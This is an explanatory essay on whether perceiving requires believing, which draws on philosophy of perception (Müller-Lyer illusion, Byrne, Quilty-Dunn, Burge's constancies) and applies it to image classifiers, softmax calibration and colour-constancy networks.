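# Whether a learning system can perceive without believing

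## The question, and how a layered network produces an answer

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two horizontal lines of equal length. Short fins at both ends of one line fold back over it, like arrowheads, while the fins on the other line spread outwards, and the line with the spreading fins looks longer. Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, devised the figure in 1889. Suppose a woman lays a ruler along both lines, finds they match, and looks again. She now knows the lines are equal, but one still looks longer. Philosophers call this a known illusion, in which something still looks a certain way to a person who knows it is not that way.

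On one reading, she perceives something that she does not believe. Philosophers have long argued about whether that reading is right, and the same question now arises for trained neural networks. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label with a number, for example "cat, 0.62". Something inside the program varies with whether the photograph shows a cat. It is much less clear whether anything in the program takes it to be true that there is a cat and, if nothing does, whether the classifier might still perceive one.

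### Representation, perception, belief, endorsement

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* explains this through two senses of the word "contents". The contents of a bucket are the things inside it. The contents of a newspaper are what its stories convey, and the stories may be wrong. Representations have contents in the newspaper's sense, so to state the content of a visual experience is to state what the world would have to be like for the experience to be accurate. Someone who looks into a mirror without realising it may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her. Her experience is inaccurate, because accuracy would take a red fish in front. (Some philosophers deny that experiences are accurate or inaccurate at all, and place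 the error in the judgments that people go on to make. The accuracy view dominates the recent literature, though.)

People can have different attitudes to the same content. One person may hope that there is a cat on the sofa, while another doubts it and a third believes it. The encyclopedia uses "attitude" broadly, for any way of having a content, so the word also covers stages of visual processing that a person knows nothing about, provided that those stages can be accurate or inaccurate. This broad sense is useful for machines because we can ask what content a state in the middle of a network has and, separately, in what way the network has that content.

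A perception is a representation of present surroundings that comes about through the senses or a sensor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* distinguishes several meanings of "seeing". A person who sees *that* it is raining must be right about the rain, and the phrase implies that she also believes it is raining. She can see a half-submerged stick *as* bent even if it is straight and she doesn't believe it is bent. In a plainer kind of seeing, a daydreamer steers round the bus stops on a street without noticing anything about them. Seeing-as matters most here, since it can be wrong and can occur with or without belief. Engineers use the word "perception" more loosely. *Perception as construction of the world*, a book chapter on AI and the brain, describes networks built to identify what an image depicts as a rudimentary system for perception, but that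 description doesn't settle whether they can perceive without believing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "belief" for the attitude people have when they take something to be the case or regard it as true. A belief need not be solemn or involve reflection; most people believe that they have heads. Beliefs normally influence reasoning and action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Belief*, divide this role into what typically causes a belief (seeing rain), what the belief typically causes (picking up an umbrella, for someone who wants to stay dry), and how it interacts with other mental states along the way. Many theorists also work with degrees of belief, or credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

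Endorsement means accepting a content as true rather than merely representing it. The word owes something to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 distinguished "X is green" from "X looks green to me". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars thought that a speaker picks the cautious phrase when something has raised the question "to endorse or not to endorse". One line looks longer to the woman with the ruler, but she declines to endorse that it is. *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, an essay on Sellars, attributes to him the view that observation draws on both the ability to tell stimuli apart reliably and the ability to take up a position for which one can give reasons. A good classifier plainly has the first ability.

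### Two questions that are easy to run together

Under these definitions, believing and endorsing sound like the same thing, since both mean taking something to be true. This makes it easy to confuse the question of whether perceiving requires believing with the question of whether believing requires endorsing.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing a claim requires endorsing it. In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) ask whether a company or a committee can literally believe anything, and they argue from the premise that belief requires endorsement. Borgoni (2018), in *Unendorsed Beliefs*, describes people who acknowledge that they hold a belief but do not endorse its content. An example would be someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice but keeps noticing it in her unguarded reactions. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, extends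 the idea to perception and argues that a perceptual belief may persist even when the perceiver does not endorse it.

The woman with the ruler does not endorse the inequality she sees, but this shows that she doesn't believe it only if believing requires endorsing. An argument from known illusions to the conclusion that people can perceive without believing therefore needs that premise too. A critic who argues that a classifier has no beliefs because it never endorses anything relies on the same premise, and that argument alone doesn't settle whether the classifier perceives.

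### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. For each input, every unit takes a value, called its activation. Each connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a weight, a learned number that multiplies the activation passing along it. The receiving unit adds up the results. In the middle layers, it then applies another rule to the total, such as replacing a negative number with zero. Without such a rule, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last has one unit for each label. The layers between hold features, patterns that help to tell the labels apart.

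Take a classifier with two labels, "cat" and "dog", whose earlier layers have already turned a photograph into two features. Suppose that pointed ears activate one of them and a long muzzle activates the other. (Features in real networks seldom have such tidy meanings. To find out what information a layer carries, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations.) This photograph activates both features equally, so the features are (1, 1). The weights into "cat" are (2, 0) and the weights into "dog" are (0, 1.5). Each label's score is the sum of the features times their weights:

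- cat: 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2
- dog: 0 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.5

Scores like these, which engineers call logits, can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

- cat: e² / (e² + e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 0.62
- dog: e^1.5 / (e² + e^1.5) = 4.48 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 0.38

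The network itself ends there. A separate step chooses the label with the highest output, and the program then prints "cat, 0.62". *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) makes this separation explicit in its formal set-up.

The weights come from training. A training program gives the network a photograph whose label is known and compares the outputs with the ideal answer, 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference. If the photograph does show a cat, the "cat" output is 0.38 too low and the "dog" output 0.38 too high. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 0.38 × 1 = 0.038 to each weight into "cat" and subtracts the same amount from each weight into "dog". If the features stay the same, the network now gives "cat" 0.66 for that photograph. The program adjusts the weights of the earlier layers on the same principle and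 repeats the procedure over a very large number of pictures.

After training, the weights, which store what the network has learned, normally stay fixed. Only the activations, which represent the current photograph, differ from one photograph to the next. Activations can also differ while the photograph stays the same, for instance if an instruction amplifies one feature relative to another (a change of gain). A top-down influence is an effect on processing that comes from stored information, a task or an instruction. Philosophers speak of cognitive penetration when what someone believes, wants or hears from others changes what she perceives.

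A language model works on pieces of text called tokens. As Keeling and Street (2024) describe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, it ends with a softmax step that estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A vision-language model takes an image together with text and answers in words, so the wording of a question about a photograph can affect the answer.

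### What the number 0.62 is

The output "cat, 0.62" compares "cat" with "dog". The arithmetic gives little support to the natural reading, that the classifier is 62 per cent confident that there is a cat. Softmax makes the outputs sum to 1 whatever the photograph shows, and the network has no output for "neither". A teapot that activates neither feature gives features of (0, 0), scores of 0 and 0, and outputs of 0.50 and 0.50, although a sensible observer would put both animals close to zero. The outputs also depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101.5 would give the same 0.62 and 0.38.

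The number also depends on a choice of scale. Halving both scores before the softmax step gives "cat" 0.56 and doubling them gives it 0.73, but the winning label stays the same. Engineers use this to calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its outputs so that about 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated and tended to score their answers too high. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models scored their answers too low on the kind of pictures they had trained on. One of these models, ConvNeXt, correctly labelled 86.2 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, but its scores differed from its actual accuracy by 0.094 on average. Dividing all its pre-softmax scores by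 one well-chosen constant cut that gap to 0.016.

This operation changes none of ConvNeXt's answers. If the output simply were the network's degree of belief, an engineer could make the network surer of everything by changing one constant after all the layers had run, which seems implausible. The improvement also doesn't carry over to all pictures. Hekler and colleagues found that the same kind of rescaling made another model, EVA, worse calibrated on heavily corrupted images. Calibration is a match between scores and hit rates over a particular collection of pictures, and it can fail on another collection.

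Even a perfectly calibrated score need not be a credence. Keeling and Street describe the ordinary notion of a credence as a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes and explains her actions. They write about language models, whose output probabilities researchers sometimes read as credences. If a model gives the token "True" a probability of 75 per cent after a statement about who directed a film, the researchers conclude that it is 75 per cent confident in the statement. Keeling and Street allow that such models might have credences, but doubt that this method measures them reliably. They repeat a warning from the engineering literature that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

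The gap is easier to see in the cat classifier, because the calculation does not determine what happens to the 0.62. An electronic cat flap might open at any score above 0.6. A logging program might write the number to a file that nobody reads. A robot might compare the score with the sound of barking from the same direction and turn to look again, or run a separate check on whether the activations came from the camera or from noise in the circuits. Psychologists call the human counterpart of that check reality monitoring, which means judging whether an internal representation comes from the world or from imagination or noise. The features, weights and output are identical in the cat flap, the logging program and the robot. A belief normally affects reasoning and action, so whether any of these machines believes there is a cat depends on parts that the two-feature network does not have.

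## Whether perceiving is already a kind of believing

If perceiving includes believing, a machine that perceives a cat already believes a cat is there, whatever the rest of the program does with the output. Byrne (2021) defends the view that perceiving includes believing in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, but acknowledges that almost all other philosophers reject it, chiefly because of illusions that people recognize as illusions.

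### The argument from known illusions

The usual argument does not rely on what the woman with the ruler declines to endorse. It starts from what she does believe:

1. The lines look unequal to her.
2. She believes that they are equal.
3. She does not hold contradictory beliefs about the lines, so she does not also believe that they are unequal.
4. So the look of the lines is not a belief.

The conclusion extends to ordinary perception if illusions and ordinary perception involve the same kind of state. Lines that really do differ in length look unequal in much the same way as the lines in the illusion. If the state is not a belief when a viewer knows about the illusion, then it is not a belief when she has no doubts either. She usually forms a belief that matches how things look, which makes the perception and the belief hard to tell apart.

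Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third is easy to overlook, and Byrne points out that the philosopher Gareth Evans leaves it out of a well-known statement of the argument. People do sometimes have contradictory beliefs, as when someone believes that a meeting is on Tuesday and also that it is on the 6th, without noticing that the 6th is a Wednesday. The lines are harder to explain this way, because the woman has both contents in mind at once and knows that they conflict.

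Byrne and Quilty-Dunn both deny the third step. Kathrin Glüer accepts it but denies that the fourth follows. In her view, an experience is a belief about how things look. The woman believes that the lines *look* unequal and that they *are* equal, and these beliefs do not conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that this view seems to rule out simple creatures that have experiences but cannot form beliefs. A lizard, for example, would need beliefs about how things look, which seems implausible. Jack Lyons objects only to the extension to ordinary perception. He thinks the state is a belief in ordinary cases and stops being one when the perceiver learns of the illusion.

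### Reid, Armstrong and Pitcher

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, divided perceiving into a sensation and a belief. The sensation is a feeling that represents nothing, so only the belief can be right or wrong. When Reid looks at a tree, he believes at once, without reasoning, that it exists and has a certain shape and size. He takes this belief to be part of perceiving the tree.

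Reid could explain many apparent errors of the senses as errors of reasoning. In his example, a man accepts a counterfeit guinea. He sees the coin's colour, shape and stamp correctly but wrongly concludes that it is genuine. This explanation doesn't work for the Müller-Lyer lines. Length is as basic a visible feature as shape, and one line still looks longer to the woman even though she has already corrected her conclusion.

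David Armstrong (1968) and George Pitcher (1971) tried to explain perceptual experience entirely in terms of belief. In the simplest version of such a theory, seeing a red fish is just acquiring, through the eyes, the belief that there is a red fish. Both philosophers discussed the objection that perceivers may know that things are not as they look, and appealed instead to a disposition, or inclination, to believe. In Armstrong's version, a woman who sees two lines as unequal but knows they are equal would have come to believe they were unequal if she had not had stronger beliefs to the contrary. He dealt similarly with people who see what they already believe. Someone who glances twice at a white wall acquires no new belief the second time, but the second glance would have given him the belief that the wall is white if he had not already had it.

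The inclination to believe explains how seeing a cat differs from picturing one, which any theory of perception has to explain. A person who sees or hallucinates a cat feels some pull towards believing that it is there, while a person who merely pictures one does not. Vividness doesn't explain the difference, because a cat seen in fog may look faint while an imagined cat is sharp. Control doesn't explain it either, because scenes we dread come to mind without our choosing them.

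Still, this retreat gives up the main point. A belief that the woman would have had in other circumstances is not one that she has, so on Armstrong's theory she can perceive an inequality that she does not believe in. Having the disposition is also not enough for perceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deaf man who hears nothing but is disposed to believe that music is playing next door because a friend has told him so. To exclude him, the theory has to require that the disposition have the right sort of basis in the senses. The woman would then be in some sensory state that inclines her towards believing the lines unequal, and the theory contains no reason to call that state a belief.

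### Byrne's lizards and bees

Byrne holds that all perception involves belief, and he starts with animals rather than people. Perception helps an animal find food, shelter and mates, plausibly by giving it knowledge of its surroundings. Bees can learn to fly through mazes and to tell two objects from three, and Byrne finds it natural to say that they know things. Since knowing something requires believing it, he concludes that bees have beliefs.

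Simple animals never resist what they perceive, so they had no need to evolve separate states for perceiving a predator and believing it is there. A single state could do both. Because evolution works by small changes, Byrne expects people to have inherited the same arrangement. On this account, people also gained an ability to inhibit the belief that comes with perceiving. The woman with the ruler believes both that the lines are unequal and that they are equal, and she lets only the second belief guide what she does.

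Byrne calls his case "hardly decisive", and it has two weaknesses. First, a critic who doubts that bees have beliefs will also doubt that they know anything in the sense that requires belief, and may say that they have only inner states that steer their flight. Second, the inference from bees to people is questionable. If a simple animal has one state that both presents and accepts, its descendants may have kept that state and added a way to inhibit it, or they may have split the two jobs between two states. Small changes could lead to either result. Byrne's argument makes contradictory beliefs a serious possibility, which is enough to cast doubt on the third step, but it does not show that the woman has them.

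Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can survive clear evidence against it, such as a measurement with a ruler. Tamar Gendler described a man hanging in a cage high above the ground who keeps trembling despite convincing evidence that he is perfectly safe. She argued that the trembling can't be caused by a belief that he is in danger, because a belief would have changed with the evidence. She attributed it to another kind of state, which she called an alief. Byrne replies that although beliefs ought to change with the evidence, it doesn't follow that they always do. For all Gendler's argument shows, the man may still believe he is in danger, even though he shouldn't. Gendler conceded in a footnote that her principle that beliefs change with the evidence was too strong as stated.

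The same reply applies to the woman. If she believes both things about the lines, her beliefs are flawed, but people's beliefs often are. Byrne compares the illusory belief to a delusion, which may persist despite all the evidence and have little effect on the person's other conclusions. The comparison makes his view coherent, but it means attributing a small irrationality to everyone who looks at the figure, which he accepts.

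### Beliefs that the believer does not endorse

Quilty-Dunn defends Reid by explaining how such a belief could form and why it would have so little influence. His main example is the Ames room, whose distorted shape makes a person in one corner look almost twice as tall as a person in another. A viewer who learns the trick knows that the smaller-looking person is just farther away, but that person still looks shorter.

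The first part of the explanation is that perceptual beliefs form automatically. Someone who opens her eyes in front of a tiger does not deliberate about whether it is there. An animal that stopped to check whether a tiger was plausible would react more slowly and be more likely to be eaten. Quilty-Dunn considers this evolutionary argument weak and puts more trust in one about design. A mind that checked every perception against all its other beliefs would face an enormous search before it could believe anything. It would be much more practical to accept what the senses deliver and correct it later if necessary. But a process that ignores background beliefs will also ignore the person's belief that what she sees is an illusion, so the false belief should last as long as she keeps looking.

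Quilty-Dunn attributes the viewer's statement that the two people are about the same height to a separate mechanism of endorsement, by which a person ascribes a belief to herself and becomes willing to assert and defend it. The viewer endorses what she has learned about the room rather than how the two people look to her. He compares the belief she does not endorse to a prejudice that someone rejects but still notices in her own reactions.

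Quilty-Dunn responds to the natural objection that a state that does so little isn't a belief. He argues that a mental state belongs to a type because of what it tends to do, and that other states can block the tendency. A man who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator may stay at his desk because he has a paper to finish, but he still believes the beer is there. Similarly, the belief about the people's heights would guide the viewer's inferences and actions if she did not endorse a contrary belief. It may have some effect even when she does, just as a tiger in a realistic virtual-reality scene can frighten someone who knows it isn't there. Quilty-Dunn gives Lyons the same answer. Lyons would have to show that the state loses the tendency altogether when the viewer learns the trick, not merely that something blocks it.

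This is a good answer to Lyons, but it does not settle whether the viewer has a perceptual belief. She might instead have some other state that normally causes beliefs. If nobody told her about the trick, that state would cause her to believe that one person was much taller, and she would act on that belief. Her behaviour would therefore be the same on both accounts. To choose between them, one would have to know whether the state guides inference and action directly or only by causing a further belief.

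### Seemings

As Quilty-Dunn presents their view, Chris Tucker, Berit Brogaard and Indrek Reiland hold that perceiving involves a seeming, a state in which things appear to be so and which is neither a belief nor a mere sensation. Brogaard argues from cases of illusion, in which something can visually seem so to a person who believes that it isn't. On this view, a woman who has measured two lines with a ruler can believe that they are equal while they still seem unequal to her. She doesn't contradict herself, because only one of these states is a belief.

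A seeming and an unendorsed perceptual belief both have content that can be true or false, and both arise without any decision and persist when the person knows better. A supporter of seemings can also accept that a seeming, unlike a wish, presents its content as true. Someone might reasonably suspect that the two sides are using different names for the same thing.

Quilty-Dunn thinks that perceptual beliefs and seemings still differ in how they connect with other mental states. Suppose a hungry person sees an apple. If he has a perceptual belief that there is an apple, it can combine directly with his desire and lead him to reach out. If a seeming did this, it would be doing exactly what beliefs do, so it must instead produce a belief, which then combines with the desire. The theory of seemings therefore requires an extra representation between seeing the apple and reaching for it, which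 experimenters could in principle look for.

Quilty-Dunn suggests testing whether perceiving involves believing with the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle whose sides aren't drawn. If people who know about the illusion are slower than others to judge that there is no triangle, he thinks they may be overcoming a belief that there is one. But the mere appearance of a triangle, if it conflicts with what they believe, might slow them just as much. A delay would be evidence of a conflict, but it wouldn't show whether the conflict was between two beliefs or between a belief and an appearance.

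The two theories also differ about justification. Tucker and Reiland hold that a seeming gives a person a reason to believe what seems to be so. On their view, if there seems to her to be an apple, she has a reason to believe that there is one. A belief that there is an apple can hardly be her reason for that same belief. Some supporters of seemings may care only about seemings as evidence and accept everything Quilty-Dunn says about the psychology. The two sides would still disagree about what entitles a perceiver to her beliefs.

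### Whether understanding begins with acceptance

Quilty-Dunn also relies on experiments that bear on an old disagreement about how people take in statements. Descartes thought that a person can understand a claim first and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that to understand a claim is already to accept it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. On either view, a person with enough time reaches the same verdict, so Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, interrupted people partway through. If Spinoza was right, interrupted people should remember some false statements as true, but their memory for true statements should not suffer.

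In their first experiment, 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The unfamiliar nouns were supposedly Hopi but were actually nonsense, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and after a pause the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Later she saw each statement again as a question and chose between "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen".

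The second experiment used faces. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men, and the word "true" or "false" told them whether each man was really happy. This time the interruption was a tone that they had to classify as high or low. The share of correct answers in the two experiments was as follows:

| What participants saw | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Statement marked true | 55% | 58% |
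| Statement marked false | 55% | 35% |
| Smile marked true | 60% | 65% |
| Smile marked false | 65% | 35% |

The pattern matches what Spinoza's view predicts, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, only 12 points of the 20-point drop for false statements came from students mistaking them for true, an error that rose from 21 to 33 per cent. The other 8 points came from more "no information" and "never seen" responses. The 12-point rise fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.067), and each student had met only two interrupted falsehoods.

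In the second experiment, the word "false" sometimes came before the face, so the woman knew in advance that the smile was not sincere, much as a viewer can know that an image is an illusion. Gilbert and colleagues found that the warning made no difference, and concluded that people may be unable to start by doubting. But they had only one interrupted false smile per person in each order, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

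Gilbert and colleagues' third experiment had no interruptions. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then saw true and false statements about it. They read some statements quickly, without having to judge them until about ten seconds later. The quick reading raised correct answers about true statements from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent and lowered correct answers about false ones from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent. The reading may only have made the statements familiar, and familiar statements feel true. Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had judged a false statement the first time did better the second time, although it was just as familiar. But those students could have repeated their earlier answer.

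Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, went on to test whether statements marked as false affect decisions. Participants read crime reports containing such statements and then recommended prison sentences. Some had to search for the digit 5 in a moving string of numbers as they read. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reports in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* that these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Readers without the extra task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. By lengthening the recommended sentences, the false statements had some of the effect that beliefs would have.

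Gilbert and colleagues had mostly used statements that are almost uninformative when false. A twyrin that isn't a doctor could be anything, so there is little to remember except the original sentence with a mental "not" attached. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, compared such cases with statements like "This person owns a television". If that is false, a reader can remember the person as unusual. Twenty students saw faces with statements of both kinds, marked true or false, and sometimes had to classify a tone afterwards. The interruption again made students remember falsehoods as truths, but only when the falsehoods were uninformative.

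Their second experiment tested what happens before readers know whether a statement is true. Sixteen students read a statement about a person, for instance that he thinks things turn out for the best, and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster if something has just brought its meaning to mind. For words that fitted the statement, such as "optimist", the students took 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was marked true, 721 when it was marked false, and 698 when they did not yet know which it was. If they had accepted every statement until they learned otherwise, their average in the third case should have been close to 626.

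A defender of Spinoza could still say that acceptance is very brief, since the statements stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough to accept something and then withdraw the acceptance. But Gilbert had predicted that people would go on treating a claim as true for as long as they could not check it, and the result counts against that. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the supporting evidence comes from invented facts, such as those about glarks, which readers have no knowledge to dispute. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. They reported in a conference abstract that people more often mistook false statements for true ones than true statements for false ones when the statements were plausible, and that the pattern reversed when they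 were implausible. A fixed habit of accepting whatever one understands would not produce that reversal.

These later results weaken the general claim about understanding more than the claim about perceiving. A reader's doubts can affect how she takes in a sentence, but one Müller-Lyer line still looks longer however implausible she finds it. Because of this difference, experiments on sentences support the perceptual theory only indirectly. Quilty-Dunn acknowledges that apparently nobody had tested whether people draw conclusions from an illusion they know is an illusion.

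### A machine that cannot disbelieve

Suppose the cat classifier cannot check or reject its output. Neither Byrne nor Quilty-Dunn discusses such a machine, so we can only infer what their views imply about it.

In Byrne's view, a system that could not disbelieve could still believe, as a lizard does even if it never doubts its eyes. So the fact that the classifier never doubts anything does not by itself show that it lacks beliefs. But Byrne credits animals with beliefs because perception gives them knowledge that they use to live, and a classifier whose output goes into an unread file does not use it for anything. His view implies only that if the classifier perceives a cat, it believes that there is one. Anyone who accepts this and is sure that the classifier has no beliefs must conclude that it does not perceive.

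Quilty-Dunn separates believing from endorsing, so he would not require the machine to endorse anything. His defence of illusory beliefs is harder to apply to the machine. The woman's perceptual belief has little effect because a contrary belief blocks it, and it would otherwise guide her. Nothing blocks the classifier's output, which has no effect on inference because the program makes no inferences. An engineer could attach a planning program, but saying that the output would then act as a belief comes close to a claim that Quilty-Dunn dismisses as trivial, that a state would be a belief if someone altered it to work like one.

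On Armstrong's theory, a machine that can form beliefs will form one from each perception, unless a contrary belief holds back its inclination to believe. A machine that can't form beliefs has no inclinations to believe either, and so it has no perceptions.

The theory of seemings is the most compatible with a machine that perceives without believing, because a seeming does not include a belief. Such a machine would be difficult to recognise, though. The main evidence for seemings in people is that things can keep looking a certain way to someone who believes they are otherwise, and a machine that cannot disbelieve will never provide that evidence. If the machine's internal state also combined directly with a goal to produce an action, it would have the connection that, according to Quilty-Dunn, beliefs have and seemings lack.

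Spinoza's view does not establish that a machine believes the content it takes in just because it never rejects any. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the view with a library that labels only its fiction, so readers take every unlabelled book for fact. Readers can infer this from a missing label only because other books have one. A machine that never rejects content is like a library with no labels, where a visitor could find out whether a book counts as fact only by watching whether people rely on it.

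## When a network's internal state counts as a perception

A machine that cannot reject what it takes in may perceive without believing, but only if it perceives at all. A thermostat doesn't seem to perceive, even though its metal strip bends as the air warms and switches the furnace off at a certain curvature. Anyone who thinks an image classifier perceives needs to explain what the classifier has that the strip lacks. Philosophers have looked for the difference in whether an internal state stays the same when only the viewing conditions change, whether it can be false, whether it depends on what is in front of the sensor now, and whether it is built more like a picture or a sentence.

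### Two cards in different light

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the distinction with an amoeba's sensitivity to light. The light's effect on the amoeba's surface can explain the response, and calling the response accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation. Burge thinks perception involves constancies, which are capacities to represent a thing or property as the same even when the stimulation changes greatly.

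The light that a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. A pale card that reflects 80 per cent of a light of 50 units returns 40 units. A darker card that reflects 40 per cent of a light of 100 units also returns 40. An eye that measured only the returned light could not tell the cards apart, so the visual system has to use the rest of the scene. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe one proposed rule, which takes the brightest surface in view to be white. If both scenes contain a white wall that reflects all the light, the wall returns 50 units in the dim scene and 100 in the bright one. Dividing 40 by each of these gives 0.8 and 0.4, the correct value for each card. The rule fails when nothing in view is white. If the brightest surface in the bright scene is a grey one that returns 50 units, the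 rule gives the darker card a value of 0.8, and the card looks pale.

A state that tracks a card's reflectance as the lighting changes is about the card rather than the light reaching the eye, and it can be wrong about the card. Burge considers perceptual constancies like this one certainly sufficient for perception, and conjectures that constancies are also necessary. He does not require the perceiver to reason, or even to represent the rule its visual system follows, just as planets follow Kepler's laws without representing them. So a network's state could still count as a perception of reflectance even if nothing in its program mentions reflectance.

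Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, doubt that constancy is enough for representation. A mammal shivers when its core temperature drops, but it can also shiver by mistake when the temperature has not dropped. On Burge's account, shivering is a mere sensory response. It differs from a constancy mechanism because it indicates something inside the body rather than outside it, but Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn a response into a representation. They also doubt that variation in the stimulation matters. A sphere casts the same outline from every angle, yet it would be odd to say that people represent cubes but not spheres. Burge could answer that constancy belongs to the whole capacity, which also handles cubes, rather than to each use of it, but this would not answer the objection about shivering.

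Ganson and colleagues argue that perception can occur without constancy, and constancy without perception. When people look at something near, their eyes turn inwards, and the angle between the two lines of sight fixes its distance. If the eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart and the angle is 6.2 degrees, then by trigonometry an object straight ahead is about 60 centimetres away. The visual system needs no assumption about what the world is usually like, but this is as clear a case of perception as any. Burge calls it distance constancy, but Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists do not use this kind of constancy in their explanations. Their other example is a fruit fly, which has to tell real movement from the apparent movement caused by its own turning. It can do this by using the commands it sends to its muscles, and Burge says that similar cases involve computation without representation.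 If these examples are right, constancy is good evidence of perception but does not define it.

### Constancy in trained networks

Networks can learn colour constancy, depending on how they are trained. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) rendered pictures of an object floating in a small room, in one of 1,600 standard surface colours, and trained networks to identify the colour. They trained ten copies of a network on pictures under many natural lights, and ten copies of the same design on pictures under a single kind of daylight. In the conditions they had trained for, the first group was correct 76 per cent of the time and the second 86 per cent, where guessing would give 0.06 per cent. Under four new lights, the median accuracy across colours was 80 per cent for the networks trained in varied light and zero for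 the others.

The successful networks used the object's surroundings, much as people do. Their median accuracy fell to 40 per cent when Flachot and colleagues removed six coloured patches from the back wall, and to zero when they pasted the object into a room under a different light. The errors tended to grow with the difference between the two lights. The networks trained in one light would have seemed excellent at identifying surface colour to anyone who tested them only in that light. By Burge's standard, only the successful networks perceived surface colour, although both groups had the same layers and the same task.

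*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared people with a network that estimates the surface colour at every point of an image, and found that the two often failed in the same conditions. Twenty people in virtual reality memorised a grey lizard under neutral light and then, under coloured light, picked the lizard that looked the same from a group of five. A score of 100 meant matching the surface, and 0 meant matching the light reaching the eye. When the experimenters recoloured an indoor scene to counteract the colour of the light, people's scores fell by 76 points and the network's by 87. Placing the lizards on a leaf that always reflected the same colour lowered people's scores by 24 points and the network's by 17. The results differed more when coloured objects were added to an outdoor scene, where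 people's scores fell by 14 points and the network's by 64, although Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's score is unstable in this condition.

That network's training target was surface colour. Vision-language models usually learn from much more general material, and their constancy is harder to assess. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 of them and found average accuracies of 72 per cent for shape, 59 for colour and 58 for size. The best, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90 per cent overall, and developers have since released much stronger models. But a correct answer in words is limited evidence of constancy, because a model that has learned from text that plates are round can call a plate round when the photograph shows an ellipse, whatever its visual states represent. Sun and colleagues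 ask whether the models have genuine constancy or only a by-product of their training data. Unfamiliar conditions are a better test. On a scale where 1 is perfect constancy, the networks of Flachot and colleagues still averaged 0.82 under a red light unlike any in their training, compared with 0.96 under a yellow light that resembled natural daylight.

### What makes a state false

A classifier that gives the label "cat" a score of 0.97 for a photograph of a cushion has produced an unusual output. We can call the output false only if there is a standard that it fails to meet.

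On the simplest theories, a state stands for whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. Adams and Maher illustrate the problem with a fossil of a dinosaur's thigh bone. The fossil's shape carries information about the bone because the bone caused it. People can misread the fossil, but the fossil itself cannot be mistaken about the bone. Similarly, if the "cat" output stood for whatever raises it, it would stand for both cats and certain cushions, so a high "cat" output for one of those cushions would not be a mistake.

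Other theories appeal to function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Likewise, a state whose function is to indicate predators malfunctions if it occurs when there is no predator. Burge objects that usefulness and accuracy are different. An animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, if all the running made it stronger and more agile, but the extra alarms would still be false.

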